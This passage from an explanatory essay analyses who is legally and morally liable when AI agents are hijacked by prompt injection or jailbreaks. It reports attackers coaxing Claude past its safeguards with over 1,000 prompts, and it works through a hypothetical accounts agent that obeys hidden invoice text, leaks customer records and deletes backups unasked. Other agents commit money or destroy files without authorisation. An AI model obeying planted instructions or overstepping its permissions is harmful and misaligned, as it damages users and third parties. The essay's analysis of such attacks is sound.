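If Claude went ahead without an answer, the UK offence would be easier to prove than the US one. Section 1 covers failed attempts to get in, and the intent need not be directed at any particular computer. An intruder trying to get into the utility's systems generally would probably have the required intent. A US prosecutor would have to charge an attempt and show that the intruder meant to enter this server, or at least any server Claude could reach.

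If the attack had interrupted the water supply, section 3ZA of the UK Act would have been relevant. It carries up to 14 years in prison for an unauthorised act that causes serious damage, or a significant risk of it, if the person intends such damage or is reckless about it. The act doesn't have to be the only or main cause, so Claude's part in choosing the server would be no defence. The intruder's ignorance of industrial systems might have helped their defence at first, but they would have found it much harder to deny knowing the risk once Claude had identified the server and explained its importance.

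The intruder's persistence would also be evidence of what they knew. *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the attackers in the wider Mexican campaign sent more than 1,000 prompts to get past Claude's safeguards and persuade it that they had permission. This shows that they knew their access was unauthorised, but not that they expected Claude to pursue the water system.

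In a US civil case, a utility in Monterrey's position could claim the cost of investigating the password attack even though the attack failed. The attacker behind the invoice would face a larger bill for the backups. But each victim would first have to identify their attacker and find money to recover.

### No reported ruling

No prosecution or court ruling in 2026 appears to have addressed whether an attacker is liable for harm that a subverted agent caused without being told to. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the US Act covers AI companies whose agents broke into other organisations during tests. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at those companies told the agents to attack outsiders. Johnson notes that people who intend to profit from a criminal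 scheme could face charges when a bot acts on their behalf. Those charges would cover the intrusions an attacker ordered, but it is unclear how far they would extend to what the agent did beyond its orders.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Under current law, a US prosecutor could charge the attacker behind the invoice with the least serious damage offence, which doesn't require proof that the attacker foresaw the deletion.

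## When do the developer and the deployer share the liability?

Attackers are often anonymous or unable to pay, so victims usually seek compensation from the agent's developer or deployer. Neither wanted to harm anyone, so a claim against them normally rests on *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Victims can sometimes also bring a product liability claim, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

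### When the danger is someone else's crime

A company accused of negligence has a weak defense in blaming the attacker if it was supposed to guard against attackers. A watchman who falls asleep can't blame the burglar, because preventing burglary is his job. Similarly, a filter for planted instructions is there to stop attacks. The risk of an attack is what makes it careless for the company to rely on a poor filter, so an attack isn't automatically an intervening act that relieves the company of liability.

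US crime victims have often sued third parties for failing to prevent the crime. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, describes a suit against a shopping centre that failed to police its car park, although company data showed that patrols could reduce crime against customers. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that infringe other people's rights. A user's malicious prompt may relieve the developer of the main liability, but a developer that negligently built a tool "so easily exploited" may still be liable for contributing to the infringement.

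The companies' best argument is that no safeguard stops every attack, as David C's doubts about prompt injection suggest. The law requires only reasonable care, but if every successful attack proved negligence, companies would have to guarantee that their safeguards never fail. A company that tested its safeguards and fixed the weaknesses it found may not be liable, even though an attacker got through.

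A company that knows its filter will sometimes fail has more reason to limit the harm when it does. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, Bloch advises companies to design everything "as though it will be circumvented". Reasonable care therefore covers both how hard the agent is to subvert and how much a subverted agent can do.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers further, with a safe harbour from tort claims over users' misuse of a model, to encourage them to join a private governance scheme. A milder version would presume that the developer took reasonable care and let the victim prove otherwise. This is easier to defend because it leaves a remedy when a safeguard was plainly inadequate. Either version would apply when a clerk jailbreaks the accounts agent to steal customer records. It is less clear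 that either would apply when a clerk processes an invoice containing a prompt injection, since that clerk did not misuse the agent.

Excess harm adds a difficulty, because a company might foresee an attack but not what the agent would do next. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether a foreseeability test suits agents that behave so unpredictably. One answer is that such failures are foreseeable as a class, even if nobody can predict a particular one. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties. For excess harm, the class can be fairly specific, since developers have published evidence that their agents sometimes destroy files without being asked.

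### What the developer controls

The developer trains the model, tests it and decides whether to release it. Krook notes that internal tests and audits can show which crimes a developer knew its model might commit. A developer that foresaw a cyberattack and added no safety features could be negligent. The major developers add such features, so a court would more often have to decide whether the features were good enough.

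Developers can test for overreach as well as for resistance to attack. Live Science reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model had problems staying within the scope of a task and seeking authorisation. A developer that released a model despite such results, without warning deployers, would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent deleting someone's backups.

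The firm would also have to prove that better training would probably have saved the backups. The outcome would depend heavily on the standard the court chose. In the invented example used earlier, the agent's model deletes the backups in 20% of runs, a typical rival in 14% and the most cautious model in 2%. If the cautious model never deletes them in a run where the agent's model would have spared them, it would have prevented 18 of every 20 deletions, so it probably would have prevented this one. On the same assumption, the typical rival would have prevented only 6 of every 20, so a claim based on that standard would fail.

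Krook also compares a jailbreak to altering a product. In a US product liability case, the victim must prove that nobody substantially altered the product after it went on sale. This comparison helps the developer less than it seems to, because a clerk who jailbreaks an agent only types text into a product designed to receive it. The comparison fits better when someone downloads an open model and changes its weights to remove its refusals.

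### What the deployer controls

The deployer of the accounts agent let it read documents from strangers, email anyone and delete backups. Each permission might be useful, but the three together allowed a stranger's document to lead to a leak and a deletion. Everett Lupton, a lawyer quoted by Live Science, suggests that companies limit agents' access, keep detailed logs, require approval for sensitive actions and stop the system automatically when something unusual happens.

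Yao proposes a more specific standard for developers, under which an agent would describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions are those that can't be undone, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship.

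A developer can build the confirmation step into its product, but the deployer or user may be able to switch it off. Yao would count this waiver against the user if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A single permission prompt at set-up does little to control an agent that then runs for months.

The agent also has to ask the right person for approval. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash asked before it reset its owner's email account, but it asked the outsider who wanted an email erased. In a jailbreak, the clerk who is stealing the records would approve each step. An approval step then helps only if a second person has to agree, and removing the permission is often safer.

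Regulation may demand less of deployers than negligence law does. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, but not to anticipate that someone might hijack an agent. A deployer could therefore comply with the Act and still be careless about prompt injection. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability but withdrew them in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). National law still governs most claims based on fault.

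### When the user is a victim too

The clerk who asked the agent to process the day's post couldn't see the hidden text and had no reason to look for it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would hold account holders responsible mainly for deliberate conduct, such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding required warnings. That would cover a clerk who invents an authorised security test, but not one who only asks the agent to process the post.

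If the developer's design kept the user from seeing what the system was doing, *Operational Agency* treats the user's failure to step in as a foreseeable result of that design. It therefore rejects any argument by the company that the clerk should have been watching the agent.

Yao compares an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it with an employee on a *frolic*, the legal term for leaving the job for one's own purposes. An employer isn't normally liable for what an employee does on a frolic. Yao likewise would not hold the user liable for an agent's frolic, but would hold the developer liable without proof of fault.

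None of Yao's four cases involves an attacker, and the invoice case fits the comparison only in part. From the clerk's side, the deletion looks like a frolic because it had nothing to do with paying suppliers. But it directly served the attacker's order, so the agent was working for someone else rather than pursuing an aim of its own. This is a good reason to excuse the clerk but a weaker one to hold the developer liable without fault, because the new aim came from the attacker.

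### Who could have prevented the deletion most cheaply?

*Delegation Rights* suggests placing responsibility on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. Economists who study law often make the related argument that the party who could prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it, because that party then has a reason to prevent it.

Different parties may be liable for the original breach and for the deletion. Preventing the breach requires making the model better at ignoring commands in documents, which the developer is usually best placed to do. The deployer could have guarded against the deletion by keeping a copy of the backups where the agent could not delete it. That copy would have survived whether the agent deleted the originals because of an attack, by mistake or to free space on a full drive.

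A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 helps to compare precautions. In its modern form, omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the chance of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the firm would lose $1 million if the agent destroyed its backups, and the chance of this is 2% a year. The expected loss is then $20,000 a year. The other figures in the table are also invented, and each row assumes that nobody takes the other two precautions.

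| Precaution | Who takes it | Yearly cost | Chance of deletion falls to | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every invoice for hidden text | User | $30,000 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Require a second person to approve large deletions | Deployer | $1,000 | 0.2% | $18,000 |
| Train the model further against destructive shortcuts | Developer | $500 per customer | 1% | $10,000 |

The clerk wasn't careless to skip the inspections, because they cost more than they save. The other two precautions are worth taking. The developer's precaution costs less, because the developer can spread a $5 million bill over 10,000 customers, but the deployer's precaution prevents more harm.

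The developer's precaution can still be worth its cost after the deployer has taken one. Once a second person has to approve large deletions, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. Further training would halve it again, saving $1,000 for $500. The cheapest-preventer argument is therefore a poor reason to make one company bear the whole loss when two different precautions are each worth their cost.

People who see dozens of approval requests a day stop reading them, so approval steps work best for a few actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting backups or sending a customer list to a new address.

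The argument changes when a criminal jailbreaks an agent and uses it against strangers, as in the attack that disabled the Australian firewall. The criminal chose that agent's permissions. The victim could protect its own systems, but it had no say in how the agent worked and couldn't add an approval step. The developer may be the only company that could have restrained the agent, although it often can't check a user's claim to be running an authorised test.

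### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability concerns the safety of the product rather than the care its maker took. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Rules from 1985 will still cover older products. Each member state must write the Directive into its own law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

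The Directive treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. If one company builds an agent around another's defective model, the victim can claim from both. A business that only uses an agent isn't normally a manufacturer, but it may become one if it develops the agent for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's.

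A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. According to the Directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. A developer could therefore hardly escape liability for excess harm by showing that nobody had programmed the agent to delete things.

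A successful attack doesn't by itself prove a defect. A court would have to decide how much resistance to prompt injection the public is entitled to expect. Manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but prompt injection is probably too well known for this defence to work. Jailbreaks may be harder for a victim to rely on, because although the Directive counts some misuse as reasonably foreseeable, its examples are inattentive machine operators and children, who are not trying to defeat the product's safeguards.

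Once a victim has proved a defect, Article 13 says a court cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability on the grounds that a third party's act also caused the damage. The introductory text gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court can still reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, for instance by carelessly failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

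The Directive also helps victims who can't inspect the agent, since the developer often holds the records needed to explain what it did. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

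These rules would nevertheless do nothing for the firm that lost its backups. The Directive compensates only natural persons, for the following kinds of loss:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

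It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, so the firm's customers couldn't use it to claim for the leak, though they might have a claim under data protection law. It would apply if someone's home assistant followed malicious instructions in an email and deleted the family photographs. If the assistant was defective, its manufacturer would have to pay for recovering them, however much the attacker was to blame. If the family had another copy, there might be no loss to compensate.

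Britain may follow the EU. In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposed treating software and AI systems as products and compensating people for destroyed data. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out that British software companies that sell to EU consumers may still have to meet the EU's rules in the meantime.

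### California's limit on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not defend a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Neither the developer nor the deployer of the accounts agent could therefore escape liability in California by saying that the agent chose to delete the backups. But the law is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, which now contains the rule, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A deployer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, and in practice this argument may rely on much the same evidence as the claim that the agent acted by itself.

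A company can also blame the attacker if its agent was subverted, but not if the agent overreached unprovoked. AB 316 may therefore help victims of ordinary overreach more than victims of attacks. It might also limit the attacker's defenses if planting text for an agent counts as "using" it, but the bill doesn't define that word.

AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new ground for suing, so the firm would still have to prove negligence or another wrong. No reported decision appears to have applied it to a subverted agent. Shapira and colleagues describe two possible grounds for claims against developers. One is US-style product liability, and the other is *unjust enrichment*, under which a court could make a developer give up profits it had made unfairly at others' expense. They add that no established doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents.

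### Dividing a loss of $1 million

Suppose an outside IT company set up and ran the accounts agent for the firm, so the deployer and the victim are different businesses. The firm spends $1 million rebuilding its records after the deletion. A US court finds both the deployer and the developer negligent and lets the firm recover this kind of loss. Recovery isn't certain in such cases, because courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the firm's contracts may limit what its suppliers owe. The jury assigns 70% of the responsibility to the attacker, whom nobody can find, 20% to the deployer and 10% to the developer.

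What the firm can collect depends heavily on the state. States disagree, so the American Law Institute sets out several alternative systems. The table applies three of them, and then a special rule for people who fail to prevent an intentional wrong.

| Rule | Deployer owes | Developer owes | Firm's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each pays only its own share | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
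| Reallocation: the others divide the attacker's unpaid share in proportion to their fault | $666,667 | $333,333 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability: the firm can collect the whole loss from any of them | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | $0 |
| Several liability, with the special rule applied to the deployer | Up to $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The firm can collect at most $1 million in total. Under joint and several liability, a company that pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others, but it bears the risk that the attacker never pays.

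The special rule, which Bublick calls the "very duty" rule, comes from section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*. A person who fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable to the victim for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. The deployer in the example would owe its own 20% and could also have to pay the attacker's 70%. If the developer had owed the firm the same kind of protection, the developer could owe up to 80%.

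A Nebraska case shows why the rule matters. Brandon reported a rape to a county sheriff, who made no effort to arrest the two attackers. Within a week, they murdered Brandon. The trial court found the county negligent but reduced what it owed by assigning 85% of the $80,000 in non-economic damages to the murderers. After a further 1% reduction for Brandon's supposed negligence, the county owed $17,360.97, including its part of the economic damages. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed both reductions.

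Bublick argues that dividing damages this way can cancel the duty it is supposed to enforce. A deliberate criminal will almost always seem far more blameworthy than someone who carelessly failed to stop the crime, so the careless party pays very little. The opposing argument is that a deployer that was 20% responsible shouldn't pay 90% of the loss. But if the attacker has disappeared, someone has to bear the attacker's 70%, and in this example the deployer is the fairer choice because the injured firm did nothing wrong.

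Many US courts have favoured dividing fault between careless and deliberate defendants. Bublick found in 2003 that courts in 22 states had recently reconsidered whether to allow this, and that 14 of them did in at least some cases. Most other states had kept older rules against it. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), Utah's Supreme Court held that an employer had a duty to take reasonable care in hiring, training and supervising its staff, but allowed intentional wrongs to be included when dividing fault.

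Georgia went further in 2025 for cases about crime on unsafe premises. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes*, a judge must order a new trial if the jury fails to assign the criminal a reasonable share of the fault. ALFA International's *Tort Reform on the Horizon* says courts presume the division is unreasonable if the criminal's share is smaller than the owner's. The law covers only owners and occupiers of premises, so it wouldn't apply to the accounts agent. A similar law for software would greatly reduce what careless companies pay in states that use several liability.

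Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* explains that under California's Proposition 51, passed in 1986, fault determines each defendant's share of non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering. California doesn't divide economic losses this way, and the cost of rebuilding records is an economic loss, so a negligent deployer there could owe the whole $1 million. The deployer could blame the attacker, as AB 316 allows, but this wouldn't reduce what it owed the firm.

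The very-duty rule is harder to apply to harm the attacker did not order. The rule concerns the risk of an *intentional* wrong, and the attacker intended the theft but perhaps not the deletion. The deployer could argue that the rule covers losses from the leak but not the $1 million spent on the records. The firm could reply that the attacker intentionally took control of the agent, and that the safeguard existed to prevent such a takeover.

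The stronger argument may depend on what the deployer did wrong. If the deployer switched off a filter for planted instructions, the firm has the stronger case, because the filter was mainly meant to stop deliberate attacks. If the deployer's only failure was to let the agent delete backups without approval, the deployer has a better case, because an approval step also guards against the agent's ordinary mistakes. A court that accepted the deployer's argument would apply the state's usual rule. If that rule is several liability, the deployer would owe $200,000 instead of as much as $900,000.

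In the original story, the firm deployed the agent itself, so the deployer's 20% is the firm's own fault. Under several liability, the developer would owe $100,000. If the very-duty rule applied to the developer, the developer would owe up to $800,000 and the firm would bear the remaining $200,000. Most courts don't let an intentional wrongdoer use the victim's carelessness to reduce the damages, so if a court treated the deletion as part of an intentional wrong, the attacker would owe the full $1 million.

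## Can the agent itself bear any responsibility?

The imaginary jury divided responsibility for the $1 million loss among the attacker, the deployer and the developer. It assigned none to the agent, although the agent chose to delete the backups. Courts have a practical reason to leave agents out, since an agent owns nothing and can't pay, but that doesn't settle whether an agent can deserve blame.

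People who call a loss "the AI's fault" may mean only that the agent's choice helped to cause it. The choice to delete the backups was a cause in this sense, and so was the full drive. They may instead mean that the agent is a faulty product, like a car with bad brakes, so the sensible response is to repair the model and claim compensation from its developer. The strongest meaning is that the agent did wrong and deserves resentment or punishment. This claim needs a different kind of evidence, because nobody resents a full drive or a brake pad for the harm it causes.

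### Control and understanding

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes them as control (enough freedom in acting) and awareness of what one is doing.

The accounts agent had control in an everyday sense, because it could have sent the customer list in parts or stopped and reported the problem. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a stricter test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. They require that the process behind someone's behaviour regularly responds to reasons, including moral ones. An agent's response to reasons can be inconsistent. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the rules lost much of its effect on Claude Mythos 5 after a few more turns of work. A person whose restraint faded that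 quickly would have at least a partial excuse.

The awareness condition covers the act, its moral significance, its likely consequences and, on some views, the alternatives. Suppose John presses a button he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill, and Mary falls and breaks her arm. John isn't to blame unless his ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he ignored a warning sign.

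An agent that obeys hidden text and sends the customer list to a thief has some excuse, because it mistakes the attacker's order for its user's. It has less of an excuse if it also deletes the backups without being told to. It has the information that the folder contains backups, and the attacker hasn't misled it about what backups are for. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse for harm the attacker didn't order than for harm the attacker did.

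Philosophers disagree about whether wrongdoers are to blame only if they have the relevant belief consciously in mind, or whether holding it without thinking about it is enough. Mythos 5 and other models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, but many of the runs that led to an attack contained no explicit reasoning about that harm. The models therefore had something that at least works like a stored belief about the harm, but those runs show no sign of the conscious thought that the first view requires.

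An agent may answer questions about harm correctly and still lack moral understanding. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up to be as cruel as his father and can't see that cruelty is wrong. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible. Some philosophers, known as attributionists, would blame JoJo anyway, because his cruelty reflects his own judgements. Unlike JoJo, current models can state the rules they break, but it is unclear whether they understand why those rules matter.

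The philosopher Gary Watson distinguishes two things that blame can involve. The first is judging that conduct reflects badly on whoever did it, and the second is holding them to account, which means making demands of them and responding adversely if they fail to meet those demands. People can easily judge an agent in the first way, since calling a model reckless describes a lasting tendency and warns potential users. Holding an agent to account makes sense only if it can understand the demand and answer for itself. An agent that apologises for deleting files may only be producing the text that usually follows a complaint. On present evidence, the case for holding agents to account is weak.

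### Does being deceived or altered excuse what the agent adds?

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that agents can deserve blame. An attack might still excuse them, depending on how it worked.

Someone who is deceived is normally excused only for what would have been justified if the lie had been true. If a clerk jailbreaks the accounts agent by inventing an authorised security test, the lie could excuse the agent for trying a supplier's password, because a real tester might want that. It wouldn't excuse hiding a mistake in the accounts, which no security test requires. In the invoice case, the agent mistook the attacker's order for a legitimate request for the customer list. Even a legitimate request wouldn't have justified deleting the firm's backups, so the deception doesn't excuse the deletion.

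Other attacks may change an agent's priorities rather than its beliefs, for example by removing the refusals from an open model's weights or assigning the agent a criminal persona. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a similar case. Ann acquired her values in the ordinary way, and neuroscientists gave Beth the same values. Beth endorses them, but Mele argues that she doesn't govern herself as Ann does. The opposing "hard line", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Michael McKenna, is that Beth acquired her values strangely, but nobody fully controls how they acquire their values.

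Developers deliberately train every AI agent to behave in certain ways, so no agent is in Ann's position. If having implanted values excuses an agent, it excuses every agent, including those that nobody has attacked. If it doesn't, new values implanted by an attacker don't excuse the agent either.

A defender of the subverted agent could reply that training gives it a settled character, which the attack overrides. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who is moved by a craving he rejects, is a human parallel. This defence is reasonable when an attack makes an agent do something it would otherwise refuse. It works less well for the deleted backups, since agents also take destructive shortcuts when nobody has attacked them. The attack gave the accounts agent a reason to free up space, but the agent may already have been willing to delete backups.

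### An employee, a burglar and a guard dog

A new employee who sends out the customer list because of a forged email from the finance director has done little wrong. The forgery is a poor excuse, though, if the employee then deletes the backups to make room for the export. The comparison fits the invoice case well here, but the employee and the agent differ in what they should have noticed. An employee would be foolish to obey a line of hidden text in an invoice, whereas a language model has no reliable way to separate the invoice's text from its user's instructions. The employee could also ask the director. Whether an agent can check an order depends on what the developer and the deployer built, so they are mostly to blame if it doesn't.

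An agent that recognises its task as a crime and carries on is somewhat like a burglar who steals the list for a client and sets fire to the office on the way out. The burglar is to blame for the fire, even if the client never wanted one. But jailbreakers often tell the agent that the work is legitimate, and the agent gets no share of the proceeds. It is also unclear what anyone would punish. A burglar is one person, but the model behind the agent may be running thousands of other agents that had no part in the theft. Retraining the model would change all of them, which is more like recalling a product than imprisoning an offender.

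Suppose a thief learns the commands for a guard dog and turns it on its owner, and the dog then bites a neighbour as well. People may retrain the dog or lock it up, but they blame the thief, and perhaps whoever trained it to obey strangers. This is the closest of the three comparisons when it comes to blame, but an agent can do more than a dog. It can read a policy on backups. It can also warn that a step will delete every email, as the agent Ash did in *Agents of Chaos*. It is therefore reasonable to expect developers to build in more restraint than a trainer can teach a dog.

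### The responsibility gap

If the agent isn't to blame for the deletion, it may seem that nobody is. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines make this a general problem, because people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally a product's instructions pass control from the maker to the user by specifying how the product will behave. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

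A machine that learns while in use can behave in ways its maker could not have predicted, and Matthias considers it unjust to hold the maker responsible for that behaviour. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money.

A typical language-model agent doesn't learn in quite this way, because its weights stay the same while it works. But what it does depends heavily on what it reads. Matthias observed that the designer of an adaptive machine gives its environment part of the control over it. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes part of that environment.

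Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the buyer that this could happen, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less they control it. The officer who launched it didn't choose the target. Sparrow argues that the machine can't be responsible either, because punishment requires suffering and the machine can't suffer in a way that would move anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

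Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear full responsibility. The accounts agent seems to be in a similar position. But the comparison also counts against Sparrow's argument. People don't usually blame a commander less because the soldiers were children. Arming someone who can't be held responsible is a serious wrong in itself, and the commander is to blame for what predictably follows. Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. This isn't true even of adults, since someone who hands a gun to a furious friend shares the blame if the friend shoots someone.

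Many replies to the gap argument start from the people who release or use the machine. Schieman grants that people are, in an obvious sense, responsible for lethal robots they let loose. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. A firm that deploys an agent also has managers who decide what the agent may do, but a lone criminal has no such hierarchy.

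Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever harm follows. A company director could do this for the accounts agent. Victims would then have someone to approach, and the arrangement answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness because the director volunteered. But the director wouldn't be guilty of a harm just because they had agreed to answer for it.

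Happe and colleagues discuss a broader proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which by default holds everyone who causally contributed to a harm fully responsible, whatever they intended. This closes the responsibility gap, but it also treats the clerk who opened the post like the attacker, unless someone shows why the default shouldn't apply.

Others accept that there is a responsibility gap but think it is tolerable. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome because people often face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone, and autonomous machines can relieve them of part of that burden. His argument might apply to a machine that has to decide which of two patients to treat. It doesn't apply to the backups, because the agent could have stopped without wronging anyone.

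The gap is also easier to tolerate if victims still get compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but someone can be legally liable without being morally to blame. Under the EU's new product rules, for example, the maker of a defective agent may have to pay even if nobody was careless.

### When there is an attacker to blame

Matthias's lift and Sparrow's aircraft go wrong without anyone attacking them. In the invoice case, someone set out to rob the firm, so there is no responsibility gap for the leak.

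It is less clear whether the attacker is responsible for the deletion. According to a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, people who are responsible for an act are also responsible for what it causes, provided they were aware enough of the likely consequences. Some philosophers require the person to have foreseen the exact kind of event that occurred, while others require only a general belief that someone might be harmed. An attacker who never thought about backups would not be to blame for their deletion on the first view, but probably would be on the second, since the attacker knew that the theft would hurt the firm.

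The general view is more convincing here. The attacker wanted to harm the firm and used an agent they didn't understand, and it would be odd if failing to think about the details were a defence. The deployer and the developer may also be to blame if they were careless, which further narrows the responsibility gap.

The responsibility gap can reopen when the attack is petty. *Responsibility gaps* describes such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility there is according to leading theories and how much there should be according to strong intuitions. Suppose a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's agent to rank it first. To change the ranking, the agent has to rebuild a database, and it wipes ten years of records in the attempt. The applicant cheated only in a small way and had no reason to expect such a loss. If the recruiter and the developer took reasonable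 care, there is far too little blame to match the damage.

That mismatch is a problem only if large losses always call for a lot of blame, and the loss of an archive in a flood doesn't. The applicant's case is harder because someone did do wrong, which makes it tempting to hold that person responsible for the whole loss.

### Two attackers, the same order

Suppose two attackers send identical invoices to two firms that run the same agent and have equally full drives. One agent deletes the backups, and the other stops and reports the problem. In the earlier invented figures, the agent deletes the backups in 20 of 100 runs, so the difference may be due to randomness in how the model generates text.

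Philosophers call this *moral luck*, meaning that people's moral standing seems to depend on something they don't control. In one standard example, two assassins fire at their targets and a passing bird deflects one bullet. In another, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, the brakes fail, and only one driver finds a child in the road. The two attackers intended the theft, as the assassins intended to kill, but they were at most careless about the backups, as the drivers were about their brakes.

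Michael Zimmerman argues that a successful assassin is responsible for more than an unsuccessful one, namely a death, but is no more blameworthy. This seems right for the two attackers too. They took the same risk with someone else's files, though only one is responsible for a deletion and owes compensation. Blaming that attacker more would mean that the model's random choices determined which of them was the worse person.

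Critics reply that this reasoning has no clear limit. If results don't matter, an attacker whose invoice no agent ever opened is just as blameworthy. So, perhaps, is someone who would have planted the text but never had the chance. Zimmerman accepts conclusions of this sort, but one can accept the first and reject the second, because someone who never planted anything hasn't put anyone's files at risk.

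### How people judge humans and AI

Ordinary people are more willing to blame an AI system than most of these arguments suggest. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in the UK and the US short stories about a user, Henry Brown, and an AI system. In the basic version, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack into accounts at a bank. Participants used separate scales from 0 to 100 to rate how far Brown and the AI had each caused the losses, so the two ratings need not add up to 100.

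| Story | Participants | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 54 | 82 | 62.2 |
| Brown tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 56 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 52 | 48 | 78.1 |
| Roles swapped: the AI tells Brown to make money by hacking the bank | 78 | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| Roles swapped: the AI tells Brown to make money, and he chooses hacking | 82 | 92.7 | 27.4 |

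Letting the AI choose the means made a large difference, but letting it choose the goal as well added almost nothing. Blame ratings followed the same pattern. When the AI chose to hack, its rating was 73.7 and Brown's was 49.7.

Swapping the roles showed that participants judged humans and AI by different standards. An AI that carried out an explicit order to hack the bank scored about 47 for blame, while a human who carried out the same order scored about 87. Carro and Lagnado also cite an experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which one human instigated a harm and another carried it out, and people generally considered the second person the main cause. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have treated an AI under explicit orders more like a tool than a hired criminal.

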